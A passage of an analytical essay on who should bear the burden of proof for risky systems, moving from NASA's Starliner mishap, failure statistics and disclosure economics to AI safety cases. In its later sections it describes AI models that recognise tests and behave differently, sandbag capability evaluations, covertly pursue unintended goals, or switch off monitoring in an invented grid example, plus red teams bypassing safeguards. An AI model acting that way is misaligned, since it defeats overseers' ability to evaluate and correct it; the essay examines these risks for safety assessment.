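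NASA already had a procedure that might have set the default this way. If it had declared the loss of control a mishap or a "high-visibility close call", its safety office would have taken over responsibility for the investigation. NASA made such a declaration for the uncrewed flight in 2019 but not for the crewed flight in 2024. Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation influenced that choice. The panel concluded that because NASA made no declaration, it was unclear for too long who was responsible for the risk and who had the authority to decide. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's 2025 annual report, which recommended that NASA rewrite its rules so that any event affecting crew or spacecraft safety clearly requires a prompt declaration.

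In February 2026, NASA belatedly classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category includes the two shuttle disasters, but also any accident that costs at least $2 million or in which a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight.

### Three root causes and Boeing's response

The investigators traced the trouble to three root causes, none of them a particular piece of hardware.

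The first was NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which left the agency knowing too little about Starliner to judge it. The panel similarly wrote in its 2025 report that a "services contract" mentality had at times conflicted with NASA's own responsibility for risk.

The second was inadequate systems engineering at Boeing, which also didn't supervise its subcontractors closely enough. As a result, thrusters operated in conditions that no one had qualified them for.

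The third was the Commercial Crew Program's goal of having two successful providers. The goal was legitimate, since having a second vehicle meant NASA didn't have to take a risk on Starliner, but it gave the overseer a stake in the developer's success. NASA acknowledged that the goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission. Isaacman still defends having two providers, so the temptation to let that goal influence decisions remains.

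Boeing did not publicly dispute any of this. In a statement that SpacePolicyOnline printed in full, it thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes" that matched the findings. It called crew safety its highest priority and said it remained committed to the plan for two providers. Boeing did not address whether it had been right to want the crew to return on Starliner.

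### Starliner in late 2026

Isaacman wrote in his letter that NASA won't fly another crew on Starliner until NASA and Boeing understand and correct the technical causes, fully qualify the propulsion system and carry out the appropriate recommendations. This is Precourt's second approach, in which the capsule can't carry people until someone shows that it is fit to.

In September 2026, NASA said that Starliner's next flight would be uncrewed, in December or January, and that the agency was aiming for a crewed flight in 2028. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that the investigation produced 61 recommendations for NASA, and that Boeing has modified the service module to keep the thrusters cooler. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that by late October the spacecraft was fully assembled and had a launch date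 in January 2027. *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (Wall, 2026) notes that NASA is still uncertain when Starliner will be certified to carry people. The space station is due to retire around 2030, so Boeing will have little time to use the certification if Starliner receives it.

The uncrewed flight will test the thermal changes and collect data for qualifying the propulsion system. NASA and Boeing have also agreed to redesign the service module's thruster valves, but they will finish that work and the crew module's new thrusters only after the flight. Even if the January mission went perfectly, they would still have to show that the parts they plan to fly with astronauts in 2028 work as well as the ones they tested.

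## Which side should carry the burden when the evidence is inconclusive?

NASA would learn very little from a flawless Starliner flight in January about how often Starliner fails. The same is true of most tests of systems that rarely fail but cause great harm when they do. If test results are the only evidence, whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose, because the results can't show either that the risk is low enough or that it is too high.

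### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and that one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising, in the sense that it would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives what they call the 95% upper bound:

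p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. At the time, keyhole surgery was growing rapidly, and some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications.

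Before Challenger's last launch, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 11.7% at 95% confidence, so that record didn't rule out losing a crew on about one flight in nine.

The formula also works in the other direction. NASA wrote a limit of 1 in 270 on the risk to the crew into its commercial crew contracts. To show by flying alone that a capsule met it, a company would need

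n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/270) ≈ 808

flights without a loss, about six times as many as the shuttle made in thirty years. A single loss along the way would raise the number to about 1,280. This test would also reject most good vehicles. A capsule whose true risk was exactly 1 in 270 would get through 808 flights only 5% of the time, and even one that was ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

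Software is easier to test, but the remaining uncertainty is still discouraging. Suppose the AI model that repairs electricity networks, in the invented case, never switches off monitoring in 400 test scenarios. The upper bound on the chance that it does so in any one scenario is then about 0.75%. If the model made 10,000 repairs a year, it could switch off monitoring about 75 times without contradicting the tests. This assumes that the scenarios resemble real use, which the overseer doubts.

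An overseer that has to prove danger is no better off. Suppose a capsule's true risk is 1 in 100, nearly three times NASA's limit. The chance that its first ten flights all succeed is about 90% (0.99¹⁰), so the overseer will probably have to argue against a perfect record. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, it would have to allow 299 flights, and any failure it saw would be an accident it was supposed to prevent.

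Both sides therefore need to know why a system works or fails, as well as how often. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, quotes Feynman's warning after the Challenger disaster that the eroded O-rings showed the joint wasn't behaving as designed. Earlier flights had survived the erosion, but that didn't guarantee later ones would unless engineers completely understood it. Evidence about why a system works or fails can be much stronger than a count of successes, but it takes judgement to interpret, and the two sides may interpret it differently.

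### When the default outcome decides

Someone who has to decide without certainty needs to know how much risk is worth taking. Let B be the benefit lost by waiting if the system would have worked, and L the loss if it fails. Going ahead gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it pays when (1 − p)B is greater than pL. The two are equal at the break-even risk:

p* = B / (B + L)

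When L is much larger than B, this is roughly B/L.

In the electricity case, the company's reading of the 400 test results left a 0.6% chance of danger, and the overseer's left a 9.1% chance. Suppose that keeping the model in the laboratory for another six months would cost $20 million in power cuts it could have prevented. What each side should want then depends on how much damage a failure would do:

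| Loss if the model fails | Break-even risk | Company (0.6%) | Overseer (9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 28.6% | Release | Release |
| $1 billion | 2.0% | Release | Hold |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | Hold | Hold |

The default outcome matters only when the break-even risk falls between the two sides' estimates, as it does for a loss of $1 billion. If a failure would cost $50 million, even the worried overseer should agree to the release, and if it would cost $20 billion, even the confident company should agree to wait. Between those extremes, both sides can reason correctly from the same test results and still disagree. More tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, so whether the model is released depends on who carries the burden of proof.

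Someone who found both estimates equally credible would put the risk at about 4.9%, well above the break-even risk of 2%, and would hold the model back. Almost all of that 4.9% comes from the overseer's estimate. When the possible loss is large, the more pessimistic estimate tends to determine the decision even if it is only one of several plausible ones, which makes uncertainty itself a reason for caution. But this also gives a lot of power to anyone willing to name a high number, so an overseer should have to give reasons for its estimate.

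Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that putting the 95% upper bound into the formula as if it were the risk, in order to be careful, can backfire. They recommend using all the available information and the whole range of uncertainty. Suppose a crew can fly in an old capsule with a known risk of 5% or a new one with 24 clean flights. The new capsule's upper bound is 11.7%, which makes the old one look safer. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the average estimate for the new capsule is only 3.8%, so choosing the old one out of caution means accepting a higher estimated risk.

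The formula also leaves out what people might learn by waiting. If they would probably find out within six months whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth more than the table shows. If nobody has any idea how to find out, waiting six months will cost $20 million and leave them with the same decision.

### Why the developer is usually better placed to carry the burden

The developer knows things about its system that the overseer doesn't, including which tests it ran but did not report. It can also produce new evidence more easily, because it can add sensors or run extra tests while building the system. An outsider has to negotiate for access first, as NASA did with the Atlas V rocket.

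Incentives also favor putting the burden on the developer, who gains from approval whether or not the system is safe, at least until something goes wrong. If the rule is "release unless shown dangerous", the developer pays for any search for hidden dangers and can only lose by finding one. If the rule is "hold unless shown safe", it can't get approval without searching. It may still search half-heartedly, but the overseer can then withhold approval.

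The company that sells the electricity model would collect the profits, while a hospital that lost power would suffer much of the damage. Courts can make the company pay afterwards, but only up to what it owns, and money can't bring back anyone who died. Wrongly approving a release may do irreversible harm, but a release that was wrongly delayed can usually still go ahead later.

Other dangerous industries have mostly accepted these arguments. *Affirmative safety* points out that designers of nuclear reactors must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. No one could show this by running a reactor and waiting, so designers have to rely on analysis. But reactors are much better understood than AI models, so the precedent doesn't show that AI developers could produce an equally good analysis.

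### Treating silence as bad news

An overseer can't ask about a test it has never heard of, but Grossman (1981) showed that it may not have to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* describes sellers whose boxes can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. A seller may say nothing, or something vague like "at least three", but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. Sellers with 100 apples will say so to get the full price. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives sellers with 99 a reason to speak up, and so on down to the empty box. Buyers end up treating silence as an empty box and "at least six" as exactly six, so sellers gain nothing by hiding the number.

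In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and named a regulated firm and its regulator as another case. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the buyer.

Under a "hold unless shown safe" rule, an overseer who knows that a developer ran ten tests but reported only six can treat the other four as failures and refuse release. This gives a developer with decent results a reason to report all ten. Under "release unless shown dangerous", the overseer can't block release just because four results are missing.

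The argument breaks down if the overseer can't tell whether the developer has anything to hide. Milgrom's proof assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that one seller in five hasn't counted the apples and can't prove it. An uncounted box holds 50 apples on average, so buyers can no longer treat silence as an empty box. In the standard model of this problem, which Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate, buyers value a silent seller's box at x apples, where

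0.2 × (50 − x) = 0.8 × x²/200

The solution is about 31, so sellers with fewer apples than that will pretend they haven't counted. Similarly, an AI developer that says it never tested for some danger may be telling the truth or hiding a bad result.

Disclosure can also hurt a company, for example by revealing trade secrets. Bertomeu and colleagues show that companies will accept moderate harm and disclose all their bad news if disasters are common enough, because silence then looks so bad. Many economists had thought that any such harm must keep some bad news hidden.

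Even full disclosure doesn't help much if the overseer can't read everything. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and the salesman picks the most favourable items. The buyer knows this and discounts the rest, but never learns what the rest contains. A small agency that receives thousands of pages of test results is in a similar position, unless it chooses for itself which pages to read.

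*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) analyses a different problem, which arises when the overseer can only approve or refuse. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose systems have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an overseer approves any system whose expected score is at least 75. Every developer whose system scores above 50 discloses only that it is "above 50". The average score in that group is 75, so the overseer approves them all, including the half it would have refused had it known their scores. Developers with scores of 90 could prove it but gain nothing by doing so, because they get approval anyway. In Grossman's account, they would have disclosed their scores to get a higher price. The paper's model also has an equilibrium in which everyone discloses, and an overseer can push developers towards it by announcing that it will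 refuse anyone who doesn't give an exact score.

People are often less sceptical of missing information than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play a game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers when it was accurate. Senders revealed about 95% of the 4s and 5s but hid most of the 2s, which was profitable because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. When players learned the true number after every round, they eventually behaved as the theory predicts. Without that feedback, they still didn't after 45 rounds. Overseers of systems that rarely fail get very little feedback, so they probably can't rely on experience to make them sceptical enough. A written rule about missing results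 would be safer.

Forcing developers to disclose everything they know may lead them to find out less. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argue that firms learn more about the risks of their products when they may keep bad results to themselves, and that society can sometimes be better off as a result. I think this is a better argument against disclosure rules alone than against making developers prove safety. A developer can avoid disclosing bad results by not running the test, but that won't help it prove safety as long as the overseer treats a missing test like a failed one.

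### Who pays for more evidence

When the developer pays for the tests, an overseer can hold out for stronger evidence at little cost to itself. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this situation with drug approval in mind. A company pays for research, whose results everyone sees, and profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. An evaluator gains if it approves a good drug and loses if it approves a bad one. As results come in, both update their estimate of how likely the drug is to be good. The company gives up if the estimate falls too low, and the evaluator approves the drug if it rises high enough.

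They compare three sets of rules, which correspond roughly to stages in the history of American drug regulation:

- The company can apply only once, and the evaluator must say yes or no without asking for more research. The company stops testing as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve, which is the break-even point derived above. This resembles the period before 1938, with doctors and patients as the evaluator.
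- The evaluator can keep asking for more research, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could after 1938. It demands more than the break-even point, because it values the information and doesn't pay for it. The company sees a longer and more expensive road ahead and abandons more drugs, including some good ones.
- The evaluator commits to a standard before research begins, as the FDA arguably has since 1962. It chooses a lower standard than it would demand if it could keep asking, because this persuades the company to continue when early results are poor.

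Suppose research is free and instant. If 90% of drugs are good and the evaluator approves a drug when it is 98% confident the drug is good, a company that needs to apply only once can get about 92% of drugs approved (0.90/0.98), including roughly 18% of the bad ones. The evaluator does much better by fixing a standard in advance, because it can then demand certainty without expense or delay and make no mistakes.

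When research is expensive or delay does enough harm, the single application becomes best for the company and the evaluator combined. An evaluator with more power ignores what the company spends on research and gains from approval, so it refuses or delays too many good drugs. Whatever research costs, fixing the standard in advance is still better for both sides than letting the evaluator keep asking for more evidence.

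This is a serious argument for leniency, but not for making the overseer prove danger. Under all three sets of rules, the company must bring the evaluator at least to the break-even point to win approval. The model also includes only the company's and the evaluator's gains and losses, so leniency looks worse if a failure would hurt people the evaluator doesn't represent. And everyone in the model sees the research results, so the company can't hide any.

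### The case against burdening the developer

Delay does harm too. People die while a good drug waits for approval, and the towns in the invented case have power cuts that the model would have prevented. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took this objection further in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle, under which nobody may act until they have shown that the action is safe, would forbid every option, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, typically those they are used to.

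Sunstein is right that "be careful" doesn't tell anyone what to do when both choices are dangerous. A burden of proof is narrower than the principle he attacks, because it applies to one decision and can take into account the harm done by waiting. In the break-even formula, a system that would save many lives has a large B, so it should be approved at a higher risk. His objection is strongest in cases such as a drug for a fatal disease, where patients die waiting and the drug's risks fall mostly on those who chose to take it. It is much weaker where a failure could be catastrophic for everyone, and Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes.

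Overseers may give more weight to the harm from a bad approval than to the harm from a bad refusal, because the public blames them more for it. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and can sue, but it is usually impossible to know who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. Henry and Ottaviani recount that Congress strengthened the FDA in 1938 after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, and again in 1962 after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. If the overseer of the electricity model counted only a tenth of the $20 million benefit but all of the $1 billion loss, its break-even risk would be 0.2% instead of 2%, and it would refuse approval even if it accepted the company's estimate.

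Some evidence suggests that drug regulation has done this kind of harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. But fewer new drugs also appeared in other countries over the same period, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole decline. And a count of drugs doesn't show how many lives the missing ones would have saved or how many people they would have harmed.

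Overseers can also lean towards approval. NASA wanted the shuttle to fly and Starliner to succeed, and it accepted too much risk. An overseer's bias depends on what it gets blamed for. A drug regulator may need reminding that delay does harm, while a customer agency mostly needs protection from the pressure of its own schedule.

Developers also worry that the demands for evidence will never end. An overseer can always think of one more test, and in Henry and Ottaviani's model it has reason to ask for one if somebody else pays. The worry is worse with AI because critics say that no amount of evidence could prove an advanced system safe. The best reply is to agree on the required evidence before anyone has results, as NASA did when it approved Boeing's and SpaceX's verification plans. If the overseer later wants more, it should have to point to something it has learned since, or pay for the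 extra work itself. But a fixed standard may miss something important, so the overseer must keep some right to raise new doubts.

Finally, large established companies can best afford to prove that their products are safe. A $30 million testing programme is 0.3% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but it could bankrupt a start-up with a safer design. Less competition can also make people less safe. NASA could be cautious with Starliner because SpaceX had a working capsule, and it wouldn't have had that alternative if the cost of certification had driven one of the two companies out.

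Overseers can reduce this problem by demanding less evidence for less dangerous systems, or by running shared test facilities. They should also avoid exempting systems that are already in use. Such exemptions add to the advantage incumbents already have, and can keep an old and dangerous system in service because its safer replacement hasn't yet been approved. These measures won't remove the problem entirely. But if a small company can't afford to show that a potentially catastrophic system is safe, its size doesn't justify exposing everyone else to the risk.

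### Rules between the two extremes

One compromise between "hold unless shown safe" and "release unless shown dangerous" is to let the duty to produce evidence move back and forth while the burden of persuasion stays with the developer. In the electricity case, the company's 400 clean results are enough until the overseer points to the model's remarks about a simulated network. The company must then answer, perhaps by showing that the model behaves the same way when researchers have convinced it that the network is real. If the company can't, the model stays in the laboratory, even if the overseer hasn't shown that it would switch off the monitoring.

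Under this rule, a doubt counts if, left unanswered, it would keep the risk above break-even. If the remarks in the transcripts justify raising the estimate from 0.6% to 9.1%, they matter when the break-even risk is 2% but not when it is 28.6%. The doubts Thiokol's engineers raised before Challenger's launch easily met this test, because the possible loss was a crew of seven and the alternative was a delay of a few days.

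The weakness of waiting for a specific doubt is that nobody can raise one about a danger nobody has thought of. No one at NASA or Boeing predicted the crew module thruster failure during Starliner's descent. The overseer also can't raise doubts about records it hasn't seen, so a company that kept its transcripts private would never have had to explain them. The developer should therefore have to meet some basic requirements and open its records even when nobody has objected.

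The required evidence can also rise with the stakes. For large losses, the break-even risk falls about tenfold each time the possible loss grows tenfold. *Affirmative safety* suggests illustrative limits that tighten as the harm grows: 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons or a widespread loss of control over AI. These limits mean little until someone specifies what period they cover and whether they apply to one system or all of them.

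These risks are also far too low to establish by running trials. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run even one realistic trial of losing control over AI. For the highest stakes, a developer would have to rely on an argument about how its system works. A sliding scale also gives developers an incentive to describe their systems as harmless, which is a good reason to let someone else set the categories. *Affirmative safety* would give that job to regulators.

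Sometimes the best way to resolve a dispute about risk is to reduce the possible loss. Suppose engineers find a way to confine the electricity model to one district, where staff can take over by hand within minutes. A failure there would cost at most $10 million, and the trial would be worth $2 million, mostly for what people would learn from it. The break-even risk is then 2/12, or 16.7%, so even the overseer, who puts the risk at 9.1%, should agree to the trial. The trial would also produce evidence about how the model behaves on a live network, which the two sides dispute. NASA's interim certifications for crewed test flights worked similarly. The overseer would learn less from the trial if the model could detect that it was in one and behave well until the wider release.

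The overseer can also make approval reversible and withdraw it if problems appear. This works only if someone notices the problems in time and can still recall the system. An overseer can order a power company to disconnect a model, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

Withdrawal is also difficult because once a system is in service, people treat its safety as established, and anyone who wants to stop it has to overturn that view. This happened with the space shuttle's O-rings and again with its foam, and each successful flight made it harder to object. If approvals expired after a fixed time unless the developer made its case again with the new evidence, the burden of proof would not gradually shift to the people with doubts.

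## What must an AI developer show in a safety case?

An AI developer that has to prove its system safe needs to present its evidence in a form an overseer can check, and the main proposal for doing this is the safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in dangerous industries had traditionally followed detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

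As Buhl and colleagues explain, a safety case has to be about the outcome. The developer has to say why the tests it ran and the good practices it followed show that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than just list them.

### From model tests to safety cases

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, wanted AI companies to produce evidence of safety for a government or government-approved body to review. When outside groups began testing models for dangerous abilities, some people thought companies should be free to release any model in which the testers found nothing wrong. Wasil objected that this left the testers to prove danger. *Affirmative safety*, a 2024 paper Wasil co-wrote, sorted the technical evidence into behavioural (what the model does), cognitive (what happens inside it) and developmental (how the developer trained it).

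The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer could make, summarised in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The developer could argue that the model can't do the harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that the model could do the harm but won't (trustworthiness), or it could rely on the judgement of other AI systems (deference). The UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research topic, and its staff helped to write the template.

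Companies then began to adopt the idea. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would make a model with certain critical capabilities generally available only if a corporate governance body had approved the model's safety case. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by September the company also required these reviews for some large internal rollouts. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as acceptable without a safety case. In effect, Google makes an inability argument for every such model without having to write it down.

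The framework also lets Google judge that a release adds little risk if similar models are already public with few protections. Google would then need to claim only that the model adds a little risk, rather than that it is safe enough. Several companies could each make that weaker claim truthfully while the total risk kept rising.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that every leading developer "make a strong argument" that its models won't cause various catastrophes, but it doesn't commit to meeting this standard if its competitors don't. It argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful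 ones would set the pace.

Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether it thinks their benefits justify that risk. The first report under its new policy covers several kinds of catastrophe. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. A Risk Report can contain everything that belongs in a safety case, but a company could also use one to conclude that a high risk is worth taking, in which case it would be accepting the risk rather than proving safety.

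### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to sell a small AI model that helps programmers, and its overseer worries that the model could help a beginner attack a water company. The company writes a safety case that loosely follows the template by Goemans and colleagues. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The safety case begins by stating how the model will be used. For one year, customers will reach the model through the company's own servers, and nobody outside the company will be able to copy or retrain it. These limits ensure the company can still take the model offline.

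The top claim is that the model will not give a novice serious help with a cyberattack on essential services. The company must define "serious", and it adopts the template's standard, under which help is serious if it raises someone without cybersecurity skills to the level of an apprentice.

To measure this, the company uses 40 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which people break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Apprentices working alone solve 12 on average, novices working alone solve 3, and novices with the model solve 6. The company then divides the top claim into smaller subclaims, and the overseer can object to each of them:

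| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible objection | What the company then owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has considered the easiest ways for a novice to do harm | A review by security experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret | A check by the national cybersecurity agency |
| The exercises are a fair substitute for real attacks | Trials with novices and apprentices | The company may have chosen exercises that the model fails | Exercises that outsiders choose |
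| Novices with the model do worse than apprentices | Scores of 6 and 12 | The company may have run or scored the tests badly | An independent rerun |
| The tests drew out everything the model can do | Better prompts and tools, and retraining on correct solutions | Attackers may have better tools, or the model may have held back | A wider safety margin and more attempts to draw out its abilities |
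| The company will notice new kinds of attack and respond in time | A monitoring plan and a shutdown procedure | Harm may come too fast, or managers may refuse to shut down a profitable product | A rehearsed shutdown and a named person with authority to order it |

The case also rests on assumptions, for example that these five subclaims together are enough to establish the top claim. The company has to state them so that the overseer can challenge them too. Finally, it lists the remaining doubts and explains why it considers them acceptable.

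A specific reason to doubt a step is called a defeater. Suppose the overseer reads the test logs and finds that the model gave up on nine of the exercises because a software tool had crashed. The company repairs the tool and repeats the trial, and novices using the model now solve 9 exercises. This is still below 12, so the company has answered the objection, but its margin has halved.

The company's records suggest that better tools and prompts will let users solve about four more exercises by the end of the year, which would bring the score to 13. With the smaller margin, the company can no longer support its claim for the whole year, although nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. It could shorten the stated use to six months, when the expected score would be about 11, and write a new case then. It could also add safeguards and base its case on them. But it shouldn't raise the threshold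 to 15 unless it has a reason other than its own result.

The subclaim about new kinds of attack is harder to defend. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a version in which the developer has a day to detect a new kind of attack, five days to revise the safety case and a day to take the model offline. Attackers have sometimes exploited software flaws for much longer than a day before anyone noticed. The developer could treat the possible delay as a remaining doubt, but someone would then have to estimate how much harm it could cause, which is very difficult for an attack nobody has thought of. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, with the developer arguing that society could absorb such an attack.

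### Arguments from inability

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to make, because a model that can't do something needs neither safeguards nor good intentions. But the argument tends to stop holding as models improve. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by spring 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to its "high risk" threshold, and Anthropic had activated stronger protections for its latest release. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least that strong against users who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It also expects that a safety case about sabotage by AI can rely heavily on limited capabilities only while the risk is "merely plausible".

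Google DeepMind published an inability argument in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do so under ordinary oversight, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at covert action as the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini didn't have the necessary abilities.

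*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputes the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both incidents required privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, but no stealth.

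How much these examples prove depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which DeepMind's safety case didn't define. The reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage meets it, but Knight Capital's loss doesn't. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm to humanity as a whole, and probably neither incident would count under that definition. DeepMind should have defined the term before anyone tested the model, since the definition can determine whether an incident refutes the case or is irrelevant to it.

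The reviewers also pointed out that a developer wants some of the abilities that would undermine its own case. For example, a model that understands its situation is more useful to customers. An inability case should therefore state which results would invalidate it, so that the company can't keep relying on it after the model improves.

### Arguments from safeguards

Once a model could seriously help an attacker, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent this. In the method that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe, the developer pays a red team to get around the safeguards and extract answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how long the team takes, then estimates how many potential attackers would be willing to spend that much time.

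Suppose an attack takes a novice 12 months without AI and three months with an unprotected model. With safeguards it takes nine months, because the novice spends six months looking for a way around the safeguards. Suppose also that 100 people would carry out an attack if it took 12 months, 150 if it took nine, and 1,000 if it took three. The unprotected model then adds 900 potential attackers, and the protected model adds 50.

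If someone publishes an easy way around the safeguards, those six months could shrink to almost nothing and the 50 could become 900. The developer in this example therefore keeps its red team working after release and buys such methods on black markets. When the estimated risk approaches the limit, it has to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a set time, such as a month. It must also show that the risk would stay below the limit for that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

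An overseer can still object to the estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, which come partly from surveys of experts. The red team may also be less skilled or less persistent than real attackers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues ask for a team that is more competent on average than the novices it represents, but such a team wouldn't be enough if the company also had to defend against government hackers.

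### Arguments from dispositions

A developer may instead argue that its model could do harm but consistently does not. The obvious evidence is good behaviour in tests, but this is weak evidence if the model can recognise the tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes seems to do. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, and cites this as a reason it can't guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage.

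If a model can recognise tests, that can weaken the other arguments too. The model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of this. They suggested retraining a model on correct solutions to draw out abilities it might be hiding, but noted that this could fail if the solutions were poor or the model knew a better method than the one it was shown. The safeguards argument has the same weakness, because it assumes the model refuses harmful requests as reliably in use as it did in the red team's tests.

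A developer might support its safety case with evidence from a model's internal workings. *Affirmative safety* proposes a test in which researchers train some models to follow instructions only when they think someone is watching, and mix them with honest ones. The developer then has to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings, using only situations in which all the models behave identically. A developer that could do this reliably would have evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour. But models trained to be deceptive may be easier to identify than one that became deceptive by accident.

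According to *Affirmative safety*, research on the detailed workings of models had not produced anything by 2024 that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states suggest that the tools have since improved. But so far these readings have been more useful for casting doubt on behavioural tests than for replacing them.

### Assessing confidence

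Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply a method called Assurance 2.0. Under this method, an unresolved challenge to a step in the argument, called a defeater, leaves that step unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the top claim. They stay unsupported if an investigation can't settle whether the defeater is right. The method therefore applies the rule "hold unless shown safe" to every step of the argument.

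The developer can refute the defeater, or remove the problem by changing the system or the argument. It can also treat a minor doubt as a remaining risk, which someone must then explicitly assess and accept. The paper suggests saving time by starting with defeaters that are likely to be right, would do the most damage to the argument and are easy to investigate.

Even after the developer has dealt with every known defeater, it won't be certain of each step. If the top claim needs seven independent steps to hold and each has probability p, the chance that they all hold is p⁷. To be 95% confident in the top claim, the developer would need

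p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

confidence in each step. At 90% per step, its confidence in the top claim would be only 48%. These seven steps made up just a fragment of the cyber case, and a complete one would have many more.

The calculation can give a lower number to a developer that divides its argument into smaller, clearer steps than to one that hides the same doubts in a few vague ones. The steps also aren't really independent, since the same team and budget may affect several of them. The paper offers a more cautious calculation that adds up the doubts. This gives a lower limit however the steps are related, but the limit quickly falls to zero when there are many steps.

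Two separate arguments for the same claim can justify more confidence than one. If each has a 90% chance of being right and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is right is 99%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and this would defeat both arguments, the combined confidence falls to about 94% (0.95 × 0.99). A third argument that depended on the same tests would add less than a percentage point.

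An overseer should also distinguish the risk a developer claims from its confidence in the claim. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its argument is sound and that the yearly risk of a disaster is therefore 1 in 10,000. If the argument is wrong, the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is

(0.95 × 1/10,000) + (0.05 × 1/100) ≈ 0.06%,

or about 1 in 1,680. Most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Beyond a certain point, lowering the claimed risk achieves very little unless the developer also becomes more confident in the argument.

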